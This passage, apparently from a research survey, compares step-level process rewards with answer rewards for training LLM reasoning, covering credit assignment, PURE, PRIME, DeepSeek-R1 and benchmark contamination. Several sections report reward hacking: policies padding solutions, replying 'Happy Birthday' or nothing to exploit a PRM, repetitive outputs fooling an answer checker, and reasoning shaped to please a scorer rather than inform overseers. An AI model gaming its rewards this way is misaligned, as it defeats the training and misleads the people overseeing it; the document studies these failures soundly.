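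The PRM, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 65.8 on ProcessBench. It scored 58.3 without outcome labels and 56.2 without human labels. Stopping the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered the score to 61.8, so the links between steps account for much of the gain.

Gan and colleagues also tested their PRM in beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions, extends each in several ways and keeps the best four again. Their PRM scored 5.6 points higher on average than the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, although the Qwen PRM is better at finding errors on ProcessBench. Even a model the same size as theirs that was trained to predict only the final outcome from each step beat the Qwen PRM by about 2.5 points. Beam search has to pick the partial solutions that the policy is most likely to finish correctly, and a value function estimates that likelihood.

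## Step rewards and answer rewards in reinforcement learning

A developer can also use a PRM's step scores as rewards for training the policy. This is riskier than using them to choose among solutions, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates. If the developer has an answer key, it is simpler to reward correct final answers and ignore the steps.

### Credit assignment

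Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result. In the first section's GRPO example, only one of four solutions to the cookie problem was right. Every token in that solution gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets about −0.58. If all four solutions begin with the correct step 4 × 2 = 8, the wrong ones push down the probability of that step along with that of the mistake.

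Here the pushes on the first step cancel out, since 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero, so the net effect falls on the steps where the solutions differ. This happens only because all four solutions share the first step. Long solutions soon diverge, so a correct step may appear in only one attempt, and if that attempt fails, nothing offsets the penalty on the step. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes credit assignment as largely unsolved for long solutions when every token receives the same reward.

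Some methods estimate each step's contribution from answer rewards alone. PPO's value model predicts the final reward from unfinished text, so a step can be credited for raising the prediction. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes VinePPO, which replaces the value model with the average reward of new continuations sampled from the same unfinished text.

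A PRM instead gives each step *t* its own reward $r_t$. Standard reinforcement learning then credits a step with all the reward from that point on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$.

### Padding a solution with safe steps

A sum of step rewards can grow with the number of steps. Suppose solution A solves the cookie problem in three steps, and the PRM scores each of them 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Solution B opens with five true but useless remarks, which also score 0.9 each, and then reaches a wrong answer in two steps that score 0.1 each. Its total is 4.7, which is higher than solution A's.

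| Rule | A: three correct steps | B: five remarks, then two wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total progress | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The sum favors B, although its answer is wrong. The lowest score favors A, and extra remarks can't raise it.

Progress is the change in the probability *V* that the policy will reach the right answer. In the table, *V* starts at 0.5, rises to 1 by the end of A and falls to 0 by the end of B. A useless remark leaves *V* unchanged and earns nothing. However many steps there are, the total depends only on the first and last values:

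$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

Rewarding each step with *V* itself would bring the padding problem back, because every remark would earn another 0.5.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real training. A policy had to rotate a complex number, and it responded with three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the rewards gave the first thinking step an advantage of 2.54 and the first wrong step an advantage of −1.07. Training on these advantages teaches the policy to think about the problem without solving it.

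Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step *w* has the lowest score of *n* steps, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its low score because they led to it. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$ and then sums as usual. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and *T* = 0.1, as in the experiments, the lowest score gets over 99.9% of the weight. In the rotation example, which used a softer weighting, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first wrong step had the lowest advantage.

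*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) rewards a form of progress. It compares two candidate next steps by estimating the chance of success after each one, and uses the pair as DPO training data if one chance is at least about 1.5 times the other. It also splits the policy into a planner and an executor, so its results don't isolate the effect of rewarding progress.

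### The case for process rewards

One argument for process rewards is that they give the policy more information. When a problem is so hard that every sampled solution fails, the answer rewards are all zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PRM scores to rank the solutions in such groups. However, the paper warns that PRMs can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers, so it centres the scores of wrong solutions before adding them to the answer reward.

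Another premise is that people can check steps. Someone who could not solve an olympiad problem may still be able to follow a solution line by line. However, long reasoning doesn't always divide into clear steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong step can be useful because it rules out an approach. Reinforcement learning may also involve millions of steps, which is too many for people to check. A PRM has to check them instead, so the policy learns from the PRM's judgement and not directly from people's.

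An answer reward gives credit for any reasoning that reaches the right answer, whereas a process reward can favour reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues presented this as an alignment advantage of process supervision. This advantage would matter most in cases like a chatbot that raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

One objection to rewarding steps that people endorse is that they may endorse too narrow a range of methods. DeepSeek at first trained its reasoning model without human-written solutions, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns could limit what the model explored. Another objection is that people can endorse the text without endorsing the computation that produced it. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that different internal processes can produce the same text and so earn the same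 reward. Rewarding written reasoning may also teach a policy to write what the scorer approves of, which would make the text less informative to the people overseeing it.

### DeepSeek-R1's answer and format rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning alone. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program scored accuracy by comparing the final answer with the answer key or running the policy's code on test cases. The format reward required the policy to put its reasoning between designated tags.

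GRPO sampled 16 responses per question over 10,400 training steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps. It had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek abandoned an early attempt with PRMs also because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

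R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but not that step rewards would have made the model worse. Testing that would take a second run with step rewards and the same model, data and computation.

DeepSeek also trained the final R1 model with some rewards beyond those for answers and format. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read, which people prefer, but slightly lowered performance.

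For open-ended prompts, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response. The final training stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

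### Errors in answer checkers

Answer rewards do not need a learned scorer, but the program that checks answers can also be wrong. A simple checker may reject "six cookies" when the expected answer is "6". DeepSeek reduced this risk by requiring the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box.

Suppose GRPO samples four solutions to a problem and only one is right. If the checker rejects all four, every reward is zero and the solutions provide no training signal. If the checker instead accepts the right solution and one wrong one, both get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them equally.

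False acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong solutions. About 2% of the rewarded solutions will be wrong on a problem that the policy solves half the time, but almost half will be wrong on a problem that it solves 2% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a mixture of step and answer rewards, and doubled the step rewards. At training step 361, the checker began to mark long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. This gives reason to doubt Cui and colleagues' description of an exact match with the known answer as an unhackable reward.

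The team tried giving these repetitive responses a reward of 0, using a program to detect them. This helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The PRM didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data had no examples of it. The doubled step rewards may have contributed to the collapse, so this run doesn't show how often collapse would happen with answer rewards alone.

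### PRIME and a PRM that keeps learning

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the PRM was trained on. Retraining the PRM on human step labels during reinforcement learning would be too slow. PRIME (Cui et al.) avoids the need for step labels by using an implicit PRM, which can be trained on outcome labels alone.

The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same language model. Each round of training then has four stages:

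1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers.
2. The method drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The PRM learns from the checked responses and gives every token a reward.
4. The policy learns from the token rewards and the answer rewards together.

Each token's reward is the difference between two successive value estimates, so PRIME rewards a form of progress.

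The baseline used the same starting model and answer rewards but no PRM. After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9% for the baseline and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. It scored higher than the baseline on six of the tests and the same on AIME.

PRIME also reached the baseline's final training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531 because of the additional work on the PRM, so it reached that reward in about half the time. The advantage persisted when the team trained for 800 steps, and when it sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of four.

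Updating the PRM during reinforcement learning was essential. A PRM trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples began with high accuracy but became less accurate when the team left it fixed. A PRM with no prior reward training, which learned only from the policy's responses, became more accurate over time and produced a better policy.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary value model could replace the implicit PRM. Adding a value model to answer rewards brought no benefit, and using the implicit PRM's estimates as the value model worked less well than using them as rewards. The results support using step rewards in addition to an answer key, but not in place of one, because PRIME's PRM depends on checked answers throughout training.

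### PURE and the lowest step score

Cheng and colleagues tested whether step rewards could work with few or no answer rewards. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to reward policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of their method, PURE, used step rewards alone, and another added answer rewards for a tenth of the problems. The baseline had answer rewards for all of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

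| Starting model | Before training | Answer rewards | Step rewards | Step rewards and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step rewards alone matched answer rewards, and a mixture of the two did best for all three models. Methods with step rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the baseline's accuracy on MATH problems. But the table excludes the cost of PRM800K's human labels.

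The mixture's headline lead over answer rewards, 53.3 against 48.3, is weaker than it looks because 4.5 of the 5 points come from one test, AMC23, where the mixture solved nine more of the 40 problems. On the other four tests, the mixture averages 46.0 and answer rewards average 45.3. The results for the two other models are better evidence, since the mixture leads by about 3.5 points on those four tests.

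The rule for assigning credit made a much larger difference. When the team summed the step rewards, training collapsed at step 25, with or without answer rewards. By step 80, the policies' average accuracy had dropped to around 30, below the starting model's 39.5.

Using the lowest step score as the reward delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With step rewards alone, the number of correct answers eventually fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. In one run, this happened at training step 270. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. A harmless sentence contains no error, and a response with only one step has no later step to lower its minimum score. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems was enough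 to remove the advantage of this strategy.

### One process score per response

Several methods from 2026 evaluate the steps but combine the results into one reward for the whole response. Every token in a response still gets the same advantage, so these methods give partial credit to solutions but don't solve the credit assignment problem.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the share of the policy's steps whose calculations matched the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for very long responses. They tested this reward alone, an answer reward alone and three mixtures of the two. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, and its last column gives the share of logically sound solutions in a sample of 45 problems.

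| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1 | 56 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4 | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3 | – |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |

The policy trained with step rewards was the most accurate, but its reasoning was the least sound. According to the abstract, step rewards led to more valid steps, but the results in the table contradict this. The policy's solutions differed from the worked solutions by 6.5 steps on average and often contained contradictions. Matching individual calculations doesn't ensure that the whole argument is coherent, so this result is evidence against the premise that rewarding steps produces reasoning people would endorse.

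The comparison also gives process rewards more information, since they need a full worked solution to each problem, while answer rewards need only the solution's last number. It is unclear why the small mixture scored 4.5 points below answer rewards alone, though differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

For *ProcessThinker*, a study of questions about videos, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, used no PRM. They scored each step by Monte Carlo estimation with four continuations, then averaged the scores over at most six steps. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, averaged 56.3% on four benchmarks. All three reward schemes used the same training otherwise:

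| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.6 |
| Answer and steps | 57.9 |
| Steps only | 59.7 |

The largest difference was on VideoMathQA, where step rewards alone scored 31.7% and each of the other two schemes scored 27.9%.

The "steps only" method still uses answers, because a program checks the answer of every continuation. Scoring one response takes up to 24 continuations, so this scheme used far more computation than answer rewards. A fairer test would give the baseline enough additional responses to match that computation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for continuations can offset the benefit of needing less data.

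Adding answer rewards helped in PURE but not in these two studies, and the difference may be due to where the step rewards came from. PURE's step rewards came from a learned PRM that the policy could exploit, and checked answers limited the damage. In the other two studies, the step rewards already depended on worked solutions or checked answers, so a separate answer reward provided less new information.

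Han and colleagues base their process score on the policy's hidden states and attention patterns instead of its text. Their reward model learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and they update it during training. Adding its score to existing methods raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 2.88 points on average. Single-attempt accuracy improved less, rising on average only from 45.5% to 45.7% with GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model. The score also depends on outcome labels, so the study tests reading the model's internal state more than supervising its steps.

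### How much outcome data can teach

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether outcome supervision fundamentally requires more data than process supervision. They consider a fixed set of *n* solutions, each with *H* steps. A solution's true reward is the sum of its step rewards, but the data contains only the total.

Their method searches for a function that gives each step a reward, so that the rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. A developer can then use the estimated step rewards in any algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error for a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

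$$\big|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \ \lesssim\ H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the learned step rewards, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the bound omits a constant factor.

The coverage coefficient *C* measures how well the data represents the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the data, *C* is large and the guarantee is weak.

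The theorem shows that coverage of single steps is enough for outcome data to be at most a polynomial factor in *H* less efficient than process data, rather than exponentially less efficient. Earlier reasoning suggested that outcome data would have to cover whole solutions, which is much harder. If a new policy is twice as likely as the policy that produced the data to make each of ten choices, the complete sequence can be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. The ratio for single steps can stay much lower when many routes lead to the same state, as different move orders do in a board game.

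This helps less with language models. If the state is the entire text so far, then once two solutions diverge, they never reach the same state again. The state at the last step contains the whole solution, so the two kinds of coverage become equal. Process supervision relies on the same coverage, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but both may need an impractical amount of data.

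The assumption that step rewards add up to the outcome also matters. If the step rewards are correctness labels, the cookie solution with two cancelling errors violates it. Developers can satisfy the assumption by assigning the whole reward to the last step, but that reward provides no information about the earlier reasoning.

The theorem concerns the amount of data, not computation. Finding the best reward function could be very slow, and ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to find it. The theorem also requires data that already cover good solutions, but a policy learning a hard problem may take a long time to produce its first one. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. Step rewards could therefore still save a great deal of training time.

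A second theorem supports rewarding progress. When a developer can check answers or sample continuations, the advantage function of any policy is an optimal process reward. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, which is the progress measure from the cookie example. Using only the value after the step as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started the policy partway through correct solutions and rewarded only the final answer. If a policy gets each of the three steps in the cookie example right half the time, it succeeds in 12.5% of attempts from the beginning but 50% from the last step. A failure from the last step also shows roughly where the error is. Mixing early and late starting points improved average accuracy on eight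 reasoning tasks by 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the method needs a correct solution to each training problem.

Outcome labels can also train a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. Its reward depended only on the whole-solution verdict. After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, it reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, above the 78.3 of the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM. The model could already reason well when this training began, so outcome labels did not teach it to check steps from scratch.

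### What laboratories report

Answer rewards are the standard choice in published research. *ConsensusBench* (September 2026) calls outcome-based reinforcement learning the dominant approach to training reasoning, and names GRPO and two later methods that use a single signal for a correct final answer. DeepSeek is the clearest example of a leading laboratory that has explained this choice.

OpenAI has not published the full training recipe for its reasoning models o1 and o3. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026), people believe that OpenAI combines PRMs with outcome rewards. This belief rests on the company's earlier research with PRM800K and a general description of o1's training. Neither source establishes that OpenAI used step rewards to train these models, though it could be using them without disclosing it.

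## Open code, open data and reproducibility

Academic studies usually release more about their methods than OpenAI has about o1 and o3, and what they release determines which checks other researchers can make:

- Rerunning an experiment takes the original code, model weights, training data, labels, prompts, random seeds and scoring code. If the authors saved their sampled solutions and scores, others can recompute the final figures without the models. A rerun shows whether a reported number is right, but not whether it holds anywhere else.
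- Repeating a result with new data or models takes a precise description of the method, including the labelling instructions and the rule for combining scores. It doesn't need the original weights.
- Inspecting the data takes the training examples, their labels and the test items. It can expose wrong labels and contamination, the overlap between training and test data that inflates a score, without anyone training a model.

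The table below compares what seven studies released. Three of them test how far to trust reported gains in mathematical reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested published policies under uniform conditions. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained policies on rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) checked whether policies had memorised their test problems.

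| Study | Released | Obstacle to a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | PRM800K's step labels, labelling instructions, grading code, scored test solutions | The generator and reward models, built on GPT-4, are private |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights of the finished PRMs | The release doesn't include their training labels |
| Li and colleagues (*EnGRICH*) | Code | Outside models wrote the rubrics and graded the critiques |
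| Yue and colleagues | Code; prompts and judging guidance promised | The DeepSeek judge ran on its developer's servers |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Code, prompts, outputs, a packaged software environment | Results still vary with hardware |
| Shao and colleagues | Code, models, training logs | Qwen's pretraining data is private |
| Wu and colleagues | Code | Qwen's pretraining data is private |

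Published code is less useful when it calls a model that someone else runs. Li and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to write reference rubrics and GPT-5.5 to grade critiques. If a provider changes or withdraws such a model, the same code may give different results or stop working.

A licence determines what others may do with a release. Yue and colleagues chose Apache 2.0, which allows copying, modification and commercial use as long as users keep the required notices. Permission to reuse a mixed dataset is harder to establish, because each source can have its own terms. The 60,000 training pairs in *EnGRICH*, for example, come from eleven datasets.

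### PRM800K after its release

Because OpenAI published the scored test solutions, anyone can recompute the best-of-N results of Lightman and colleagues. But nobody outside the company can score a new solution with their PRM, or retrain the ORM and PRM from the same GPT-4 base. Outsiders also can't reproduce the selection of solutions for labelling, because OpenAI used successive versions of the private PRM to select them.

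Other researchers have still found PRM800K's labels very useful. Song and colleagues built PRMBench's faulty solutions from correct ones in the dataset, Xie and colleagues measured Monte Carlo labels against its human labels, and Cheng and colleagues trained PURE's reward model on it. Each team can also decide how to treat steps labelled neutral.

PRM800K includes 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, so a team that trains on it and then uses MATH's full test set is testing mostly on problems from its training data. The 500 problems that OpenAI held back have since become a separate benchmark, MATH-500.

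Zhang and colleagues removed overlaps with their test sets before training a PRM on the labels. The PRM averaged 64.9% in best-of-8, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. In the original experiment the PRM clearly beat voting, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the different outcome may not be a failure to replicate.

| | Lightman and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
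|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| PRM built on | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| Solutions per problem | Up to 1,860 | 8 |
| Test problems | 500 from MATH | Seven datasets, including MATH |

The original PRM's lead over voting grew as it chose among more solutions, so the number of solutions matters. The policy matters too, because PRM800K only labels solutions from OpenAI's generator, and a PRM trained on those labels may score Qwen's solutions less accurately.

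On MATH, which both experiments used, the Qwen team's PRM scored 86.9% and voting scored 87.1%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 92.0% of the problems, so even a perfect scorer could have beaten voting by only 4.9 points. Most of the PRM's average deficit comes from two other tests, Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, where it trailed voting by 4.1 and 2.9 points. Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so 4.1 points is about 11 problems.

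The Qwen team's finished PRM later reached 67.6% in the same setup, so some improvement was possible. The result therefore shows that PRM800K's labels don't guarantee a PRM that beats voting when the solutions come from a new policy and there are few samples per problem. A closer replication would train an ORM and a PRM from the same open model and have each choose among hundreds of solutions per problem.

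### Skywork's overlap with RewardBench

Skywork released its first preference dataset, with about 82,000 pairs, in 2024. Because the dataset and RewardBench were both public, a text search could find prompts they shared. Skywork then removed 4,957 pairs (6%) whose prompts overlapped substantially with RewardBench's. All of them came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts were generated by a language model, so the overlap could have been accidental.

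Skywork also retrained its reward models on the cleaned version. Their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated the original scores by much. Sharing a prompt is also less serious than sharing the responses and the label, because the reward model still has to rank answers it hasn't seen. But a search for matching words misses paraphrases, so the cleaned version may still overlap with RewardBench.

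INF-ORM's training data was a version of Skywork's cleaned dataset, so the overlap that Skywork removed can't explain why INF-ORM scores about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

The training pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* also come from public sources, so they could overlap with older benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is a better test of these models because most of its prompts were unpublished until 2025, so the Llama-based model's lead there is harder to attribute to contamination than its scores on older benchmarks.

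### Different versions of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can use different subsets of the benchmark. Yue et al. and Li et al. both leave out the 102 Ties items, and Yue et al. also set aside 500 other items to develop their judging guidance.

| | Malik and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,865 | 1,263 | 1,763 |
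| Domains in the average | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| How a judge chooses | Picks one of four, or rates each | Picks one of four | Compares the right response with each wrong one |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | – | 55.8 | 52.3 |

In the last column, an item counts as correct only if the right response wins all three comparisons. Qwen3-4B, used without extended reasoning in both papers, scores 3.5 points lower under this rule. On RM-Bench, where both papers compare responses in pairs, it scores 69.4 and 69.9. How the winning response is chosen therefore probably explains much of the difference on RewardBench 2, although the prompts, sampling settings and test items also differ.

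Leaving out Ties can also change the gap between two reward models' overall scores. The Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3-8B leads INF-ORM by 1.9 points with Ties included and by 5.0 without it, because INF-ORM does much better on Ties.

Even within one paper, the test items can vary by model. Li and colleagues drop HelpSteer3 items with prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, but Qwen and Gemma models divide text into tokens differently, so 1,264 of the 1,287 items remain for Qwen3-4B and 1,247 for Gemma 3 12B. The difference is too small to matter much, but readers can judge that only because the paper reports the counts. Two scores can be compared only if both papers state the items, the format and the averaging rule.

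### Random seeds, software and hardware

A policy samples its responses, so its accuracy changes from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine policies 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC23, which has 40.

They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *k* runs has a standard deviation of

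$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, trained on R1's solutions, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. The average of ten runs is therefore uncertain by about 1.5 points. More runs would reduce this sampling noise, but they can't show how the model would do on a different set of 30 problems.

Several teams had reported improving this model with reinforcement learning, and Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the results. The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, and the largest gain, 2.6 points, was smaller than its uncertainty of about 2.9. DeepScaleR did better in the retest. It scored 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with an uncertainty of about 2.6, and also improved on AIME 2025.

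Other details of the test mattered too:

- Running one Open-RS model on five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 accuracy by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.
- Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points.
- One policy scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, although a second policy scored 26.6% with both.

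These figures are for policies. A scalar reward model does not sample its output, so its accuracy on a fixed benchmark hardly changes between runs. But a different training seed produces a different reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy often chose different responses. Any test that samples from a policy or trains one also has the variability that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. Repeated runs are needed to confirm a difference like the nine extra AMC23 problems in PURE's results.

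Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested a policy that Cui and colleagues had trained with PRIME. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all six tests, including 43.9% against 38.7% on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the policy under supervised fine-tuning, although PRIME is a reinforcement learning method. The retest confirms that the policy performs well, but it doesn't show whether step rewards are the reason, because it included no matching policy trained on answer rewards alone.

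### Gains that appear only on Qwen models

Much of the research on rewards for reasoning uses Qwen2.5 models, which have open weights and are strong at mathematics. All the results in PURE and in Palandye and colleagues' comparison of step and answer rewards come from these models.

Shao and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. The table shows the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points over the untrained model's score of 49.4%.

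| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Nothing (each response had a 50% chance) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewards with no information about correctness produced almost three quarters of the gain on MATH-500. The same rewards gave most Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models little or no improvement, and made some worse.

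One explanation is that training strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, which the model couldn't run. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its solutions contained code.

Random rewards should strengthen each of the policy's habits as often as they weaken it. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never does, because it can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1. Clipping therefore limits probability increases for rare tokens more than for common ones,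 which strengthens the policy's existing habits.

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
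| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. When given an even smaller part of one problem, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B added the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. These completions are strong evidence of contamination, because nobody could infer the missing text from the beginning.

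To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions. On these problems, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's accuracy. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination and not from Qwen's mathematical strength. The experiment does not justify ruling out mathematical strength, because long calculations test a narrower skill than competition problems, and a behavior that helps with one may not help with the other.

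Two later papers address the question but don't settle it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and attributes the effect to particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its authors believe Qwen hadn't seen, and found that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. However, Qwen could still have seen the test problems.

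Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Against that baseline, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and rewards for correct answers about 14. The two papers used different settings, so the comparison is rough. But in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt alone raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards had.

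An improvement over an untrained Qwen2.5 model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works. Comparing two rewards on the same starting model is more informative, and a third run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs even when the reward carries no information. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on several model families. The experiments on whether benchmark scores predict a policy's quality are less exposed to this problem, since most used Llama, Tulu or Pythia policies.

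### Keeping public tests useful

OpenAI kept the MATH-500 problems out of PRM800K but couldn't keep them out of other companies' training data. Once a test is public, copies spread across the web, and developers who collect web text can train on them unknowingly. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, three policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 2 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but their scores changed by −0.9 to 2 points on AIME 2025. Contamination could explain the difference, but developers may also have tuned their methods on the older exam.

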